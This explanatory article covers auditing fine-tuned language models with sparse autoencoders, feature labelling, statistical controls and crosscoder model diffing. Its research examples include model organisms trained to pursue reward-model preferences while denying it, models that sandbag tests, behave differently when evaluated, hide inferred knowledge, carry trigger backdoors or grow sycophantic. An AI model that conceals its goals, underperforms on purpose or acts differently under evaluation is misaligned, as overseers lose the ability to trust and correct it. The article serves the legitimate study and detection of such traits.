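# Auditing what a language model acquired in fine-tuning with interpretability features and circuits

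## What an audit of a fine-tuned model looks for

A large language model is a neural network that developers first pretrain to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. They then fine-tune it, a phase many call post-training, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and keeps to a certain manner. An audit of a fine-tuned model investigates what else the model learned during fine-tuning, such as a habit of speech, a preference, a piece of knowledge or perhaps a goal. Some of these traits are unintended, and the model may produce answers denying that it has them.

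Auditors can question the model and study its replies, or use interpretability methods to study the numbers the network computes while writing them. Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4 as part of its pre-release testing. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the audit covered hidden goals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### From text predictor to assistant

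A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues the text it is given rather than answering it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Given a question, it may write more questions, because many web pages go on that way. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional workaround, which is to place the request inside a written dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model continue the Assistant's lines. Fine-tuning builds on this by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training, until good Assistant lines become the likely continuation.

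Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample instructions. Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then optimise the assistant for high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes less compute. It trains the assistant on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no separate reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code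 that passes tests.

These methods make some answers more likely and others less likely without specifying a character trait, so the model can learn anything that separates the two groups. Reward models also have their own biases. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) shows a reward model that scored an answer with extra spaces between the words higher than the same answer with normal spacing.

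*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a less visible case. The researchers followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training stages. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly, had the user object, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after DPO, although the DPO data contained no examples of a model giving in to a user's objection. Only 4% of the conversations in that data had more than one exchange, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 of those.

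The problem arose because, in about half of the pairs, a large model had written every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to cave in. A model trained only on those pairs caved in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels reduced the rate to 0.6%. A developer could have read the whole dataset without finding anything wrong.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior far outside that task. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people. Their explanation is that each training example counts as evidence about the Assistant's character, and someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious in general. The broad effect disappears when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, which supports this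 explanation, though they are unsure how complete it is.

### What a model can acquire

An acquired characteristic is a behaviour, preference, goal or piece of knowledge that a model has because of fine-tuning. These categories overlap, but each requires a different kind of search.

The simplest thing an audit looks for is a habit of style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one that began with GPT-5.1, when the company's models started using goblins and gremlins frequently in their metaphors. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality option with a reward that accidentally favoured mentions of such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit also spread beyond that option. During training, as creature words became more common in responses given under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion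 in responses given without those instructions.

A model's preferences are what it favours or opposes, and they may not show until a relevant subject comes up. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in a set of test models, including opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, which might not affect an answer about cooking.

Hidden knowledge is information that a model uses but denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 500 first-person questions about health, lifestyle and similar matters, whose answers all suited a user of one gender. No training example stated the gender. The model inferred it and gave advice that fit, but when a user asked directly about their gender, it replied that it had no such information.

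A conditional behaviour appears only in certain situations. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) only when it is being evaluated. After training, the model did add them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. Type hints are harmless, but the same mechanism could produce a model that behaves well only during tests.

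A goal is the hardest to establish, because it has to explain many behaviours at once, including some that training never rewarded.

Most of these examples are model organisms, a term borrowed from biology for models that researchers train to have a known trait. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) calls the planted behaviour a simplified proxy for undesired behaviours that arise naturally. Because researchers know which trait they planted, they can check whether an audit method identifies it correctly. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a good model organism must also keep the general abilities of the model it came from and not carry artificial traces of its training that would make the trait too easy to find.

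### Inside the model while it answers

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). Both take the list as input and add their results to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call the list at one layer for one token an activation. After the last layer, the network turns the latest token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

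An activation is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more active the feature is. A single number in the list rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for features with tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. They label each feature by reading passages that activate it.

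A circuit is a set of features and the causal links between them that produce a particular output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento".

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous document, with markers showing where each turn begins. In Anthropic's format, these are labelled "Human" and "Assistant". After the assistant marker, the model writes its reply token by token, basing each token on all the text before it. The markers are tokens too, so they have activations. Auditors often examine the activations at the assistant marker because the model has by then processed the question but not begun its answer. A tester can also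 open a user's turn and have the model write the user's words, which sometimes reveals things the model conceals when writing as the assistant.

### Why questioning may not be enough

Cywiński and colleagues call a method black-box if it only feeds tokens to a model and samples what comes next. This includes ordinary questioning and techniques such as writing the first words of the assistant's answer and letting the model finish it. White-box methods need access to the model's internals. Outside auditors who examine a model before its release generally get only black-box access.

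Black-box testing finds only the behaviours that the chosen prompts elicit. In AuditBench, flattery and self-promotion appeared in ordinary replies, but other planted behaviours may appear only in specific contexts. OpenAI discovered the goblins partly by luck. It was checking GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include the word in the check.

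Asking the model directly has a different weakness, because it depends on an honest answer. The AuditBench models often confessed when asked, but did so far less often after Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to.

White-box auditing assumes that a model must represent knowledge internally to act on it. The model that denied knowing the user's gender gives some support to this, because its activations carried strong signals of "female" while it wrote the denial. However, Cywiński and colleagues picked their published examples for clarity. An auditor might therefore find a trait in a model's internals before finding a prompt that reveals it. But examining internals may not be the best method, since the most effective technique in the same experiments was a black-box one, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer.

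### The model that pleases reward models

Researchers have repeatedly studied one model organism whose goal is to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly and to conceal that it is doing so. Anthropic built the original from Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which later used it to test a new tool, describes two stages of training.

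In the first stage, the model was trained on invented documents about a nonexistent research paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, that lists 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some are innocuous, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Others could cause serious harm, such as avoiding telling people to see a doctor. In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding that it did so.

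In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, whose weights anyone can download. They began by training on the same invented documents, presented as plain text. This could only imitate extra pretraining, because this Llama was already an assistant. For the second stage they used DPO, because reinforcement learning requires complex infrastructure. They sampled six answers to each request, four of them under a private instruction to maximise the reward model's score. A judging model counted how many of the listed preferences each answer had an opportunity to satisfy and did satisfy. They used the two highest-scoring answers as the preferred ones and the two lowest as the rejected ones.

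A third stage trained the model to conceal its goal. Claude devised conversations meant to make the model confess, and DPO rewarded answers that did not reveal it. Concealment fits the goal, because one of the invented preferences is an intense dislike of answers admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour.

In one exchange, a user asked the model to explain anything it liked and then critique itself. The model chose photosynthesis, gave an efficiency of 3.5% "or roughly 1:28 odds", and closed by recommending documentaries. The user then asked where the odds and the recommendations came from. The version from before the third stage attributed them to biases in reward models and cited the Oxford study. The finished version replied that odds were simply a helpful way to express probabilities. The finished version's confession rate was close to zero across 100 automated interrogations,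 and remained so in further tests where the interrogator already knew the secret.

There is good evidence that the model learned something more general than a long list of habits, perhaps a goal. Sheshadri and colleagues kept five of the preferences out of the second stage by removing every example in which they detected one. The model still began to act on those five more often, although it had been trained only on descriptions of them.

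Another test gave a weaker result. The researchers showed the model news articles that attributed a new preference either to reward models or to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the original model's tendency to favour the reward models' preferences over other people's grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama version barely changed, so the evidence that it learned a general goal is weaker than for the original model.

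The finished replication also reveals the biases less often than the original model. The original revealed information about them in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's turn, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about the assistant in the third person. Both figures are near zero for the replication. Its makers released a version from each training stage, and *When are concealment features learned* has since compared these versions to see when features linked to concealment change.

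### The order of work

Suppose an auditor who knows nothing about this history asks the model for a hummus recipe, and the recipe includes chocolate. A full white-box audit would go roughly as follows.

1. Read the features that are active while the model writes the recipe, and at the marker just before it.
2. Compare them with those of a reference model, such as the same model before fine-tuning, to separate what the model acquired from what was already there.
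3. Trace which features led to the word "chocolate", and through which links.
4. Describe the activations in sentences, using a second model trained to translate them.
5. Intervene by strengthening or suppressing a suspect feature, and see whether the chocolate goes away.
6. Confirm by behaviour, with new prompts on which the suspected trait predicts a particular answer.

The early steps of an audit produce hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues explicitly treat circuits this way, tracing them in a simplified stand-in for the model and then testing them by intervening in the model itself. They consider the effect on the model's actual output the most important check. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives a small example of going from hypothesis to test. A language model conducting an audit inferred from another model's internals that the other model recommended bottled water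 too often, then confirmed this by talking to it.

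## Reading features on assistant dialogues

An audit starts with a list of the features that are active while the model answers. Auditors can't read this list directly off an activation, because models appear to represent far more concepts than an activation has numbers, giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the rest. This is called superposition, and it makes single numbers in an activation hard to interpret. To separate the concepts, auditors train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or use an existing one.

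### Splitting an activation into features

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million features. In their design the encoder computes the strength of feature i from the activation x:

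fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights as long as the activation. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The constant bᵢ shifts the total, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The full list of strengths is the sparse code. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dᵢ by its strength and adds everything up, along with a constant c:

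x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large collection of activations:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. The penalty multiplies each strength by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, without changing anything else.

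This toy example illustrates both terms. The activation is (5, 4), the dictionary has three features whose directions all have length 1, c = 0, and λ = 0.3.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Constant | Score | Strength after ReLU | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (1, −0.75) | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | (1, 0) |
| Chocolate | (0, 1.25) | −0.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Bread | (−1, 1) | −0.1 | −1.1 | 0 | (0, 1) |

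The decoder computes 1.9 × (1, 0) + 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.84, 3.92). The squared error is 0.16² + 0.08² = 0.032, the penalty is 0.3 × 6.8 = 2.04, and the loss is 2.072.

A code with recipe at 5 and bread at 4 would rebuild the activation perfectly, but its penalty would be 2.7. The SAE uses chocolate rather than bread because the penalty is smaller. That is a reasonable guess about what the model represents, but it could be wrong. Recipe at 2 and chocolate at 5 would also be exact, but the loss would be 2.1, slightly more than the 2.072 for the SAE's code. The penalty thus pushes strengths a little below their proper values, an effect called shrinkage. Templeton and colleagues believed shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs.

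The top-k variant removes the penalty, so training minimises the reconstruction error alone. Its encoder computes every score, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the strengths in the example can reach exactly 2 and 5. With k = 1, only chocolate remains, and the readout omits the recipe even though the model is writing one.

Real dictionaries also leave out a good deal of the variation in a model's activations. In each of the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Together they explained at least 65% of the variation, so up to 35% remained unexplained.

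### How a feature gets its label

Dictionary training produces features that are numbered but not labeled. To find out what feature 31,164,353 of the largest Sonnet dictionary responds to, Templeton and colleagues ran a large collection of text through the model and pulled out the passages where the feature was most active. Nearly all of them mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. Millions of features are too many to label by hand, so a language model reads each feature's top passages and writes a short description as its label.

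Labels fit strong activations better than weak ones. The Golden Gate feature, for example, also responds faintly to other bridges and monuments. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations matched the description for each of four features, chosen for their simple interpretations, and weaker activations matched less well. The researchers had more trouble measuring cases where the concept is present but the feature stays inactive.

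Top passages can also be misleading about what activates a feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a feature in a Gemma 2 model whose automatic label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but whose main trigger was informal French phrasing. The paper's system finds such mistakes by writing a dozen texts that should activate the feature if the label is right and a dozen similar ones that should not, then revising the label where the predictions fail. Some features have no single good label. For one feature, the label "coding snippets and equations" fit about as well as a label about medical research terms.

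The general benefit of revising labels is less clear. A revised label ranked first for about 80% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the labels, and for only 64% when GPT-4o mini did. But each original label competed with up to four revisions, and with four, a random pick would favor a revision 80% of the time. The French example is still a good reason to use fresh text to test the label of any feature that a finding depends on.

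### Choosing dialogues and positions

A trait can appear among the active features only if the dialogue is relevant to it. For the model that pleases reward models, a recipe request would work, because one of its preferences concerns chocolate. An auditor who does not know the trait needs a wide mix of ordinary requests. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues instead used 50 fixed questions, most of them about the model itself, such as what it optimises for without users knowing. These questions can be reused on any model, but a question about secrets is likely to activate secrecy features in an honest model as well.

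The auditor then has to choose which token positions to read features at, and the assistant marker is only one option. Features in the user's turn mostly reflect the request and what the model infers about the user. Features in the answer are a mix of those that track the words just written and those that influence the words to come.

Templeton and colleagues give an example of why the position just before an answer is worth checking. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. The model cannot do this while the word is still in the conversation, but it answered as though it had. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active immediately before that answer. When they strengthened the feature, a technique called steering, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

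*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) systematically tested which positions are most worth translating into text, though with a different tool from SAEs. Ranking positions by chat structure alone usually worked better than using signals from the model's computation. On three of four datasets, 5% of the positions gave nearly the same chance of finding an explanation about the threat as all of them. SAEs read the same kind of activations, so chat structure is probably a sensible guide for them too, but the benefit varied with the audit task.

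After choosing positions, the auditor takes the strongest features at each one and filters out the uninformative ones. The AuditBench procedure took the top 50 features per position at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed features about syntax and other low-level details, then scored whether the remaining features at each position shared a theme. The procedure discarded positions scoring below 0.4, a threshold Sheshadri and colleagues chose by trying different values on 12 of their test models. Lower values let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many positions. Such a filter could also discard the evidence, since a single odd feature among many about cooking makes a position less coherent. The SAE readout gave the language model conducting the audits little help.

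Ranking features by strength can miss ones that matter to the answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for the Los Angeles Lakers, California and the Los Angeles area all mattered to the answer, "Sacramento", but they ranked only 70th, 97th and 162nd by strength across the prompt, so a top-50 list would have missed all three.

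### Controls and chance

Many of the features that activate most strongly on any dialogue reflect its format or grammar. To filter these out, auditors usually compare the dialogues being studied with similar control dialogues that should not involve the suspected trait, and keep the features that are more active on the studied dialogues. For the hummus recipe, good controls might be other recipe requests answered by a model without the trait, or cooking questions that give the model no opportunity to suggest chocolate.

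With tens of thousands of features, some will differ between the two sets by chance. The public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B has 65,536. A statistical test gives each feature a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference between the sets. If no feature really differed, and all were active often enough to test, about 3,277 would still have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold.

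Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, 65,536, which lowers the threshold to about 0.00000076. This keeps the risk of even one false positive below 5%, but it can miss real differences. In the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/65,536. Every feature up to that point stays on the list. On average, at most about 5% of the list should be false positives, which is tolerable if the auditor tests the features next anyway.

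With thousands of dialogues, even a trivial difference can have a small p-value. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando therefore require a minimum effect size, measured as the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread within each group, in addition to applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Tokens from the same conversation share a topic and a style, so 1,000 tokens from one dialogue are much weaker evidence than 1,000 dialogues.

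### What happened when Claude was asked about itself

Templeton and colleagues made an early, simple comparison of this kind in their 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet. They asked the model questions like "How do you feel?" and "What's going on in your head?", then removed the features that were also active when they asked about the weather. The remaining features concerned robots, destructive AI, consciousness, emotions, entrapment, and ghosts or spirits. Another of these features activated on text about people who say they are fine but don't mean it.

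The researchers concluded that the model's representation of itself as an assistant draws on common stories about AI and is heavily humanlike. They warned that an active feature for dangerous AI does not imply malicious goals, since the model might use it to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless. Similarly, a feature for emotions might be active because the model is denying that it has them. They expected any model that had read about deception and power-seeking to have features for both, so finding a deception feature is little evidence of whether the model deceives.

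Another reason for caution was that neither the text used to train the SAEs nor the passages used to interpret the features contained conversations in the "Human" and "Assistant" format. Some features still responded strongly to that format. One appeared to represent dialogue and the notion of an assistant, and suppressing it made the model describe itself as a person.

Templeton and colleagues asked, but did not answer, which features are active when someone asks Claude about its goals and values, and which are active during jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They also left open whether features could be used to detect that fine-tuning had made undesirable behaviour more likely, the most important question for an auditor.

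### Concealing and confessing answers

An independent researcher has since investigated a narrow version of that last question on the Llama replication of the model that pleases reward models. The training data for the model's concealment stage pairs two answers to the same prompt, one that hides the goal and one that admits it. The researcher ran 3,573 of these pairs through the finished model, averaged the layer-50 activations over the tokens of each answer, and passed the averages through a public SAE.

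After Bonferroni correction, 43 features were significantly more active on the concealing answers. The exact count may be slightly off, because one of the five examples listed has a p-value of 0.0000045, which is above the threshold. One feature activated most strongly on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Another responded to answers that praise the question and then drift away from it. The same features showed no difference on the pairs that had taught the model to exploit reward-model biases, which did not involve concealment.

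The signal disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of final answers. The two versions of each conversation are identical until the last answer, so including the shared part dilutes the difference. The choice of statistical test may also have contributed. The write-up describes a paired test, which compares each answer with its partner, but the published code treats the two sets as unrelated. Variation between conversations can then hide a small difference within each pair.

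Repeating the analysis on the original Llama separated what training had added from what was already there:

| Feature | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original Llama | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 | Acquired in training |
| 6725 (stock AI phrases) | 0.0122 | 0.0015 | Mostly acquired |
| 53054 (praise and deflection) | 0.0398 | 0.0200 | About half already present |
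| 57634 | 0.0171 | 0.0283 | Already present |

The last of these was not among the 43, but it came up consistently across runs. An auditor without the original Llama could easily have mistaken it for an effect of the training.

The experiment is weaker evidence about concealment than one might infer from the number 43. The code feeds each answer to the model as bare text, without the user's question or the chat markers. The experiment therefore measures how the model processes existing evasive text, not what it computes when it evades a question. Training had also rewarded these answers, so some of the features might reflect familiar wording. The researcher made no causal claims and did not test the effect of suppressing the features.

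### Which features fine-tuning disrupts

Concealment training is unusual. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) examines how ordinary fine-tuning affects features. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a small model that was already an assistant, on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school mathematics problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools.

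Chopra used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction, to compare the activations before and after fine-tuning. It stayed at 0.96 or higher in every case. The feature strengths changed far more. At layer 22 of 26, their similarity fell to 0.557 for the sentence task and about 0.71 for mathematics and refusals.

The contrast arises partly because a cosine similarity of 0.96 still allows a sizable difference. It corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and for two activations of equal length, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one. SAE features also have thresholds, so a modest shift can switch many of them on or off. The result still shows that an auditor should not take similar activations as a sign that fine-tuning changed little.

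To see which features changed, Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations along each one, and counted the features that switched on or off. For the directions that caused unusually many switches, a language model sorted the labels of the ten most affected features into groups. Many had no obvious connection with the task. At layer 22, features for programming code were the largest group for both the sentence task (40%) and the mathematics task (25%), though neither task involves code. An auditor who compares a model before and after fine-tuning should therefore expect many changed features to be unrelated to the trait.

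These percentages come from very few features, though. The 40% is four out of ten, and the 25% is five out of twenty. Small numbers also undermine a more striking claim, that safety training affects early layers more than late ones. Chopra reports 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but he looked up ten features for each unusual direction, so the comparison is between three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

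### How a reading can go wrong

Besides having wrong labels, a dictionary may lack a feature for the trait. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends heavily on how often it appears in text. They estimated that a dictionary would need around a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, and a trait invented during fine-tuning may be even rarer.

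A larger dictionary also doesn't just keep a smaller one's features and add new ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* checked 22 safety-related features from the one-million-feature dictionary and found related versions of only 7 among those listed for the 34-million one. One person made this count and may have missed some, because larger dictionaries often split a broad feature into narrow ones that are easy to overlook. "San Francisco", for example, became eleven features. An auditor can look for gaps by prompting the model with concepts it has clearly learned and checking whether matching features appear. If they often don't, the absence of a suspicious feature is very weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the corresponding concept.

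Another problem is that the SAE may have been trained on a different model. SAEs take a lot of compute to train, so auditors often apply one made for the original model to its fine-tuned version. This can work, perhaps because fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts the model already has. But the results vary. SAEs for base models lost much of their accuracy on a fine-tuned Gemma 2B but held up reasonably well on a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. A clearly higher reconstruction error on the audited model than on the original is a warning sign. Comparing the error on chats with the error on ordinary web text also shows whether the SAE handles conversations badly. Even when the average error is low, the SAE can fail on the few tokens where the trait is active. Crosscoders are meant to address the mismatch between models by learning one set of features from both at once.

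The hardest error to notice is mistaking a feature that tracks the topic of the dialogue for one that tracks the trait. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) has a good example. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, and a team of auditors had to work out which models had learned to do it. After the game, researchers applied an SAE to two of the sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, and compared feature activity on test questions and everyday chats. Some of the most active features were for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which look like signs of sandbagging.

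They then looked at the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B from which both models came. Its most active feature on the test questions had the label "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the model had not openly refused anything. The feature was not in the top 20 on the everyday chats used as controls, so comparing against them would have made it look more suspicious. The controls differed from the test questions in subject and style, which was enough to produce a false alarm.

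A more promising feature, for admitting that information might be incorrect, had similar problems. Its activation rose more from chats to tests in Cedar than in ordinary Llama, but mostly because it was unusually low in Cedar's chats. It also correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. The researchers remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped the auditors. Controls on the same subjects as the tests would have removed some of the confusion. The clearest check was the comparison with ordinary Llama, but the rules of the game did not let the auditors use that model.

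## Comparing the model with its version before fine-tuning

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can compare the two and concentrate on what changed. Researchers call this model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken it to software developers reviewing only the code that changed since the last version. Fine-tuning uses far less compute than pretraining, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its effects to be limited in scope and easier to interpret than the whole model.

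Most of these methods run both models on the same text. For example, if the audited model has written a hummus recipe with chocolate in it, the auditor also feeds that recipe to the reference model and records both models' activations. Because the text is identical, any difference in the activations comes from the models.

### Choosing the reference model

The choice of reference model determines which traits can show up as differences. The Llama model trained to do what reward models rate highly was built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so comparing the two isolates the effects of that training. But Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had already been fine-tuned into an assistant, and any odd habits it acquired then would be present in both models and wouldn't show up in the comparison. To find those habits, an auditor needs a version from before all fine-tuning, and then has to separate them from the other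 changes that made the model an assistant.

Using a later checkpoint as the reference limits the comparison to later training. Comparing the finished Llama model with its version from before the concealment stage would show mainly what concealment training changed. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues similarly compared Gemma-2-9b-it, which was already an assistant, with a copy given further preference training by a method called SimPO. The concepts the copy gained mostly strengthened its safety mechanisms.

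A sibling is a model with the same ancestor and nearly the same training, but without the suspected trait. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used siblings to study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoored model, they trained a sibling on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger first or second among all tokens for some of the backdoored models, and just as high for the siblings. Comparing the two showed that the method had found something fine-tuning taught the model to notice, whether or not it also taught the model a backdoor. Outside auditors will seldom have such a sibling, because training one requires the original prompts.

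If no related model is available, an auditor can still compare the model with an unrelated one, but many of the differences will have nothing to do with fine-tuning.

### Crosscoders

Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one shared set of features. The encoder takes both models' activations for the same token and computes a single list of feature strengths. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from that list. If fⱼ(x) is the strength of feature j on text x, the rebuilt activations are:

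ĥ_base(x) = b_base + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,base

ĥ_chat(x) = b_chat + Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,chat

Each feature has one strength but two directions, one per model, and b is a constant for each model. The original version minimises both reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty:

Loss = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

If a feature does not help to rebuild the base model's activations, training shrinks its base direction towards zero. The lengths of the two directions should therefore show which model uses the feature. Minder and colleagues compare them with a score called the relative norm difference:

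Δⱼ = ½ × [1 + (‖dⱼ,chat‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,chat‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖)]

Suppose a chocolate feature has length 2.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. Then Δ = ½ × (1 + 1.9/2.0) = 0.975. A feature counts as "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, "base-only" if Δ is at most 0.1, and shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6. A recipe feature with lengths 2.0 and 1.8 would have a Δ of 0.55 and count as shared.

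Some later papers instead divide one length by the sum of both and call the result the relative decoder norm. For lengths of 2 and 1, this gives 0.67, while the formula above gives 0.75, so a cut-off chosen for one formula can't be reused unchanged with the other.

### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways the L1 penalty can make concepts shared by both models look chat-only, so an auditor can't assume that every chat-only feature was acquired in fine-tuning.

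One such error, called complete shrinkage, makes a concept look new when the base model already had a weaker version of it. Suppose λ = 1 and a concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activation but only 0.4 to the base model's. Leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction gives a squared error of 0.16. Including it in full removes the error but adds a penalty of 0.4, and including half of it gives an error of 0.04 plus a penalty of 0.2, or 0.24 in total. Leaving it out gives the lowest total, so the base direction shrinks to zero and Δ rises to 1.

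The other problem, latent decoupling, can happen even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose the concept's vector has length 1 in each. One shared feature at strength 1 adds λ × (1 + 1) = 2λ to the loss. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature for the same concept, each at strength 1, add λ + λ = 2λ, so the loss does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with both features pointing in exactly the same direction.

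The proposed remedy is BatchTopK, which works like top-k but applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of text. It doesn't penalize the length of a feature's vectors, so a weak contribution to the base model can survive. A shared feature also counts only once toward the limit, while a separate pair would count twice.

To check individual features, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes the contribution a feature makes to the chat model and finds the multiplier β that best fits it to the base model's activations. It then does the same for the chat model's activations and divides the two:

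ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The test detects shrinkage when applied only to the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling when applied only to the reconstructed part.

### What the Gemma comparison found

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features labelled chat-only, most of which failed the latent scaling test. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer such features, but most of them passed.

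The researchers then tested whether the features mattered for behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The closer its predictions were to those of the unmodified chat model, the more of the difference those features explained. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ into two halves by Δ. Near the start of the answer, the top half explained 50% of the difference and the bottom half only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the features with the highest Δ did no better than the rest, so Δ did not indicate which features mattered more.

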